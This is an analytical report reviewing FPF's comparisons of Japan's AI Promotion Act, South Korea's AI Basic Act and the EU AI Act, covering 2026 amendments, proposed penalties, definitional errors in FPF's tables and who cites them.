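FPF pointed out that Japan's data protection law continued to protect people whose information AI systems process. Parliament changed that law substantially in 2026. The Cabinet approved a bill in April, and the upper house gave it final approval on 10 July, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). In the committee vote two days earlier, the Liberal Democratic Party and three other parties supported the bill, while the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, the Communists and two other groups opposed it, according to the Communist newspaper Shimbun Akahata's *個人情報保護法改定案が可決* (2026).

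The amendment makes it easier to use personal data without consent for statistics and AI development. Its central concept is "statistical processing", which the lawyer Takashi Nakazaki explains in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*. The processing must derive general trends or characteristics from large amounts of information and pose little risk to individuals. Looking for patterns across thousands of customer records might qualify, but building a profile of a particular customer would not, because the definition excludes information about individuals.

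The same amendment strengthens enforcement. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative law, said in BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) that the old conditions for issuing orders were so strict that the regulator had made only one emergency order in 20 years. The amendment relaxes those conditions and introduces financial surcharges. But Uga considered the surcharges limited and regretted that the bill did not allow group lawsuits.

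The amendment was therefore law by December 2026, but some of its practical requirements were still unsettled in the autumn. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would require organisations sharing data under the exception to publish a web page naming both parties to each deal. These rules could matter more to a company training models on Japanese data than anything in the AI Promotion Act.

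The Basic AI Plan had called for a review of the data law, which partly supports FPF's view that the plan would lead to further changes. But Japan already reviews that law every three years, so the plan was not the only reason for the reform.

### The proposal to add penalties

FPF's most accurate prediction was that the AI Promotion Act was "arguably the beginning, not the end, of the conversation". By late 2026 the government was preparing to amend the act itself. A review clause in its supplementary provisions, which FPF did not discuss, requires the government to examine how the law is working and take any necessary action. A working group began meeting on 28 October 2026 and had an outline ready by 18 November.

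The proposed duties would apply to providers of highly capable AI that could contribute to serious cyberattacks, to terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, or to major disruption through unexpected behaviour. They would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could request further information, recommend changes and issue orders. The duties would cover foreign providers if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

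A provider that neglected its safety measures could be penalized only if it then refused to report to the government or follow its instructions. The November outline did not settle the size of the penalties or how capable a model must be for the duties to apply. It also suggested caution about imposing the same duties on companies that merely build another provider's AI into their products.

Companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed requirements that companies must meet before launching a product. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the same rules to apply to foreign services so that domestic companies were not the only ones burdened.

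FPF was right that more regulation could follow, but it expected it to come through the Basic AI Plan, and the proposed penalties came from a review of the act. FPF's "innovation-first" reading still fits much of the proposal. The working group considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development or use in general, and wanted existing laws and guidelines to keep handling most risks. The 2024 panel had also wanted legal rules only where voluntary action would not be enough. By 2026 the government thought voluntary action was no longer enough for the most capable models.

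On 27 November a government panel outlined a draft bill that would, among other things, require providers of advanced AI to help prevent cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government had yet to finalise the bill and submit it to the Diet, so the act still carried no penalties at the start of December 2026.

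## The comparisons with the EU AI Act and who uses them

FPF published two tables in 2025 to help practitioners compare the new Asian laws with the EU AI Act. *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*, which accompanied the Korean post, covers nine criteria: risk tiers, the test for high-risk or high-impact AI, the duties that follow, prohibited uses, transparency, oversight, governing bodies, penalties and support for innovation.

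FPF's *Comparative table* accompanied the post on Japanese law. It adds a column for Japan to the older table, along with two criteria, definitions and scope, for a total of 11. FPF reused the Korean and European entries almost word for word, so most mistakes in the older table are also in the newer one. The worst errors are in the new rows on definitions and scope.

The main contrasts looked like this in early December 2026, after changes to the laws that FPF's tables do not cover:

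| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Four levels, plus rules for general-purpose models | High-impact AI, generative AI and very large models | None |
| Prohibited uses | Eight in the 2024 text, two added in 2026 | None | None |
| Duties for sensitive uses | Seven sets of requirements, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Five main duties, in force since January 2026 | None |
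| Main bodies | EU AI Office and national authorities | MSIT | AI Strategy Headquarters |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | KRW 30 million, generally suspended for at least a year | None |

### High-risk and high-impact AI

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a product's safety component, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, or it can fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III, such as education, employment or essential services. South Korea has no separate route for products, so a system must fall within a listed area and have a serious effect. Both tables include hiring and loan screening in the Korean list, but the Korean post omits them, so the tables are more useful to a lender.

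The two lists look similar, but MSIT has since narrowed the Korean category. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Sangchul Park explains that the ministry's guidelines largely exclude systems that leave the final decision to a person. They cover fully automated hiring but only certain kinds of loan review. The ministry said that few current uses qualified apart from highly automated self-driving cars. In the EU, software that scores individual borrowers is high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

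The Korean and EU laws both require risk management, documentation and human oversight. The EU law also sets requirements for data quality, automatic logging, accuracy and cybersecurity, which have no direct counterpart among the five Korean duties that FPF lists.

Park sees a central difference between the two laws in who owes these duties to whom, which FPF's tables do not explain. The EU act divides duties between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it, and aims to protect the people the system affects. The Korean act places its duties on a single category of "AI business operator" and mostly protects "users", meaning those who receive the product or service.

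Suppose the Singapore company sells its loan-screening software to one bank in Seoul and another in Frankfurt. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the Frankfurt bank will itself have to tell applicants that it uses the system. In Seoul, the company must notify its user, which on Park's reading of MSIT's rules is the bank, so the applicant may never receive a notice. A compliance officer comparing FPF's two columns would see a transparency duty in both and could easily miss this difference.

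### Prohibited uses and governing bodies

FPF correctly reported that neither Asian law bans any use of AI, while the EU act banned eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The EU has since added bans on using AI to generate child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

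South Korea's AI Basic Act contains no bans. Seungmin Helen Lee points out that it would only require a label on a sexual deepfake, but that a separate law on sexual violence punishes making one for distribution with up to five years in prison. A table that compares only AI statutes can therefore make a country look more permissive than it is.

The row on governing bodies has a similar gap. For South Korea, FPF lists MSIT, the National AI Committee, an AI Policy Center and an AI Safety Research Institute, but omits the PIPC, which the Korean post had treated as a second AI regulator. The National AI Committee has since changed its name, and Lee found in July 2026 that the government had still not set up the policy center. In the EU, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities do most of the other enforcement. Japan's Headquarters coordinates policy and cannot impose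 fines.

### The gap in penalties

For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the EU's highest fine is 7 per cent of turnover, or €700 million. That is roughly 41,000 times the Korean maximum of KRW 30 million, which is about €17,000 at mid-2026 exchange rates.

This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the 7 per cent rate applies only to prohibited practices, and South Korea prohibits none. For breaking the rules on high-risk AI, the EU maximum is 3 per cent, or €300 million for this company, which is still about 17,500 times the Korean maximum.

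The gap is much narrower for small companies. Under the EU Act, the maximum fine for a large company is a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, about 17 times the Korean maximum.

FPF describes EU penalties as "ranging from €7.5 million to €35 million", or 1 to 7 per cent of turnover. These figures are all upper limits for different kinds of violation, and authorities can impose less. A small company could misread the range as meaning that the lowest possible fine is €7.5 million.

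Both tables also leave out MSIT's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation, which FPF had explained in the Korean post. Having to suspend a popular service would cost a company this large far more than the fine.

### Which law reaches furthest abroad?

In its post on South Korea's AI law, FPF suggested that the law might reach further abroad than the EU AI Act, because it did not seem to apply only to AI systems placed on the Korean market.

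The EU act does not always require that either. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers and deployers if the output of their system is used in the EU. The lawyer Kim Kyung-jin (2026) discusses this rule in a guide to the EU act for Korean companies. If a company in Seoul ranks job applicants for a German employer and emails the results, the EU act can apply even if the company has never sold its software in Europe. According to FPF's own three-way table, the EU act applies to foreign companies when their system is used in the EU.

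The Korean wording is still broader in one respect, because an effect on the domestic market is enough for the act to apply. For example, a London investment fund might use AI to trade Korean shares and move their prices without anyone in South Korea using the system. But the extra reach that FPF identified is mostly theoretical, because the act places its duties on businesses that supply AI or AI-based products and services. The fund supplies neither and has no Korean users to notify.

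For Japan, FPF made the opposite mistake, writing in the three-way table that the AI Promotion Act "currently has no extraterritorial reach". According to Chambers, the act does not address the question, but discussions in the Diet made clear that lawmakers expected it to cover foreign companies. A foreign company that relied on the table might think it could ignore a Japanese request for cooperation. Doing so would not lead to a fine today, but it could be costly if Japan adopts the penalties it is now considering.

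### Is South Korea in the middle?

In the Japanese post, FPF placed the three laws on a "spectrum", with the EU at the strict end, Japan at the permissive end and South Korea taking a "middle course". Dogan Kosterit (2026), in *AI Governance in East Asia*, similarly contrasted Japan's light touch with South Korea's attempt to balance growth and regulation, and found both more relaxed than the EU.

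This is a fair summary of the texts. South Korea has binding duties, which Japan mostly lacks, but it has no bans, and its fines are much smaller than the EU's. South Korea has been closer to Japan in practice than in the texts, because MSIT has narrowed the high-impact category and mostly suspended fines.

On some points South Korea goes further or acts sooner than the EU. Park finds the South Korean law's duty to tell users about AI in advance considerably broader than the EU's. It covers all high-impact and generative AI, while the EU mainly requires notice when a system deals directly with people or helps to make decisions about them. South Korea's rules for sensitive uses have also applied since January 2026, nearly two years before the EU's equivalents are due.

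The laws' positions on FPF's spectrum are also changing, as the EU has postponed and simplified parts of its act and Japan is preparing to add penalties to its AI law. The spectrum is a useful introduction to the three laws, but a company still has to check each duty separately.

### Errors in the tables

FPF's most serious error is in how it defines an AI system under EU law. It uses the wording of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered software developed with techniques "listed in Annex I", including machine learning, logic-based and statistical approaches. The final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Critics had found the original definition too broad, according to Deloitte, and lawmakers narrowed it.

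The mistake could affect a company's first compliance decision, which is whether the law covers its product. A company with a simple statistical tool might conclude from the table that the tool's technique alone brings it under the act. Under the final text, the company must ask whether the tool infers its outputs and has some autonomy. If the company checked Annex I, it would find a list of product-safety laws.

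The table's Korean definition of AI is also unreliable. It describes AI as a system that simulates human thinking and is capable of "autonomous information processing and decision-making". In its Korean post, FPF had translated the definition as an "electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities" such as learning and reasoning. The law firm Cooley (2026) and Kang's *South Korea's AI Framework Act and Its Obligations for Businesses* (2025) give versions close to the post's. A company whose software only makes recommendations could wrongly conclude from the table that the law does not cover it.

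Several smaller errors concern South Korea:

- FPF includes Article 36 among the duties for high-impact AI, but the duty to appoint a domestic representative does not depend on whether a company's AI is high-impact.
- FPF cites Article 5 for the transparency duties on generative AI. This is probably a slip for Article 2(5), which defines generative AI.
- FPF mentions the right to an explanation in the EU act but not the Korean provision on explanations for affected people, which Kang describes. The Korean version is weaker, but the table gives the impression that there is none.

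For Japan, FPF states in the table that a "name and shame" mechanism exists, without the caution it showed in the post. But the table is more accurate than the post on the duty to cooperate, because FPF correctly writes there that businesses "are required to cooperate" with government measures.

Some of FPF's European dates were wrong when published. The Japanese post says the EU act took effect on 2 August 2024 and began to apply in stages in January 2025. According to Cooley, the act entered into force on 1 August 2024. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* says the act's definition of AI systems applied from 2 February 2025. These mistakes are unlikely to matter to a company today.

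The EU later amended the AI Act, in July 2026, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case, it moved most duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028. FPF's tables list the duties without their start dates, so readers could assume the duties are already in force.

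The one deadline in the tables is also out of date. FPF says each EU country must set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision, by August 2026. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to extend the deadline to August 2027, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*.

### Who uses the analyses

FPF appears to have published no readership or download figures for the posts or tables. The only evidence of use is a few pages that quote or cite FPF, which is too little to estimate how many people rely on its work.

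The clearest example is *What you need to know about South Korea's new AI law*, which the cybersecurity company Tanium published in autumn 2025. It quotes FPF's Sakshi Shivhare alongside a Korean lawyer and a US think-tank expert. Shivhare praised the act's use of public procurement to encourage impact assessments, but criticised its reliance on future decrees and its limited provisions on cybersecurity. She placed South Korea between the EU and Japan. Elsewhere the article calls the Korean approach "layered, transparency-focused", the same words FPF used in its post. The article doesn't repeat any of the table's errors.

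*Japan's AI Governance* (Jo and Yuki, 2026), a guide for foreign companies by two security specialists working in Japan, cites FPF for the statement that the government may "publicly disclose non-compliance". It omits FPF's caution that this was only likely, and tells companies that the risk to their reputation "is the enforcement".

The news site AlgeriaTech lists FPF's post first among its sources for a comparison of Japan and the EU, and its explanation of Japan's "agile governance" closely follows FPF's wording. It presents "name and shame" as an established power, although FPF's claim about this was uncertain. The site then recommends Japan's model as generally more feasible for developing countries.

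The claim may prove correct, but neither guide mentions that the act contains no explicit power to name companies. Neither repeats the outdated EU definition or the claim that Japan's act does not apply outside Japan.

There is little sign that academics or officials use FPF's comparisons. Searches for the titles of its two posts found no scholarly papers citing them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI regulation, cites MSIT for the Korean act. Dogan Kosterit compared the same two Asian laws as FPF, but none of the five works on her reading list is FPF's. No government document is known to cite the tables either. Officials may still know FPF's work through its workshops and private meetings, which would not show up in citations.

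### Other sources in English

The main advantages of FPF's tables are that they are free and give article numbers for most entries. Few other free sources compare all three laws in such detail. The main weaknesses are that FPF relied on machine translations and appears not to have updated the tables.

The IAPP offers more specialist knowledge, but some of it is only for members, including its analysis of the Korean act by Choi, a law professor at Gachon University in South Korea. Dogan Kosterit put an article with the same title as this analysis at the top of her reading list. Eichen's article on the Korean act is behind a paywall, but the law firm ZwillGen has posted the full text for free.

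Law firms publish a lot for free and have a commercial reason to keep it current. White & Case updated its alert on Japan after the Cabinet approved the Basic AI Plan. Hogan Lovells runs a tracker with dated entries, which is useful for checking whether something has changed but offers little analysis.

Local firms can also work from the original language. The Japanese firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) describes the act article by article and avoids the FPF post's mistake about the duty to cooperate.

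The Asia AI Policy Monitor, a free newsletter, covers the region in short news items. It is better than FPF's analyses for finding out about a new bill or guideline, but it does not replace a detailed explanation of a statute.

Park is the strongest of these sources for depth on South Korea. He works from Korean statutes, parliamentary records and ministry guidelines, translates the main provisions and compares them with the EU's. His article is free. But he has campaigned to amend the act and chaired a group whose draft became a model for the government's reform plan, so his criticisms are partly an argument for his own proposals.

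*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, is another free account that goes through the act in order, and it criticises the act's "blunt regulatory mandates". Accounts that draw on the original Korean can also contain errors. Kang translated the Korean definitions independently and well, but said the act entered into force on 24 January 2026 instead of 22 January.
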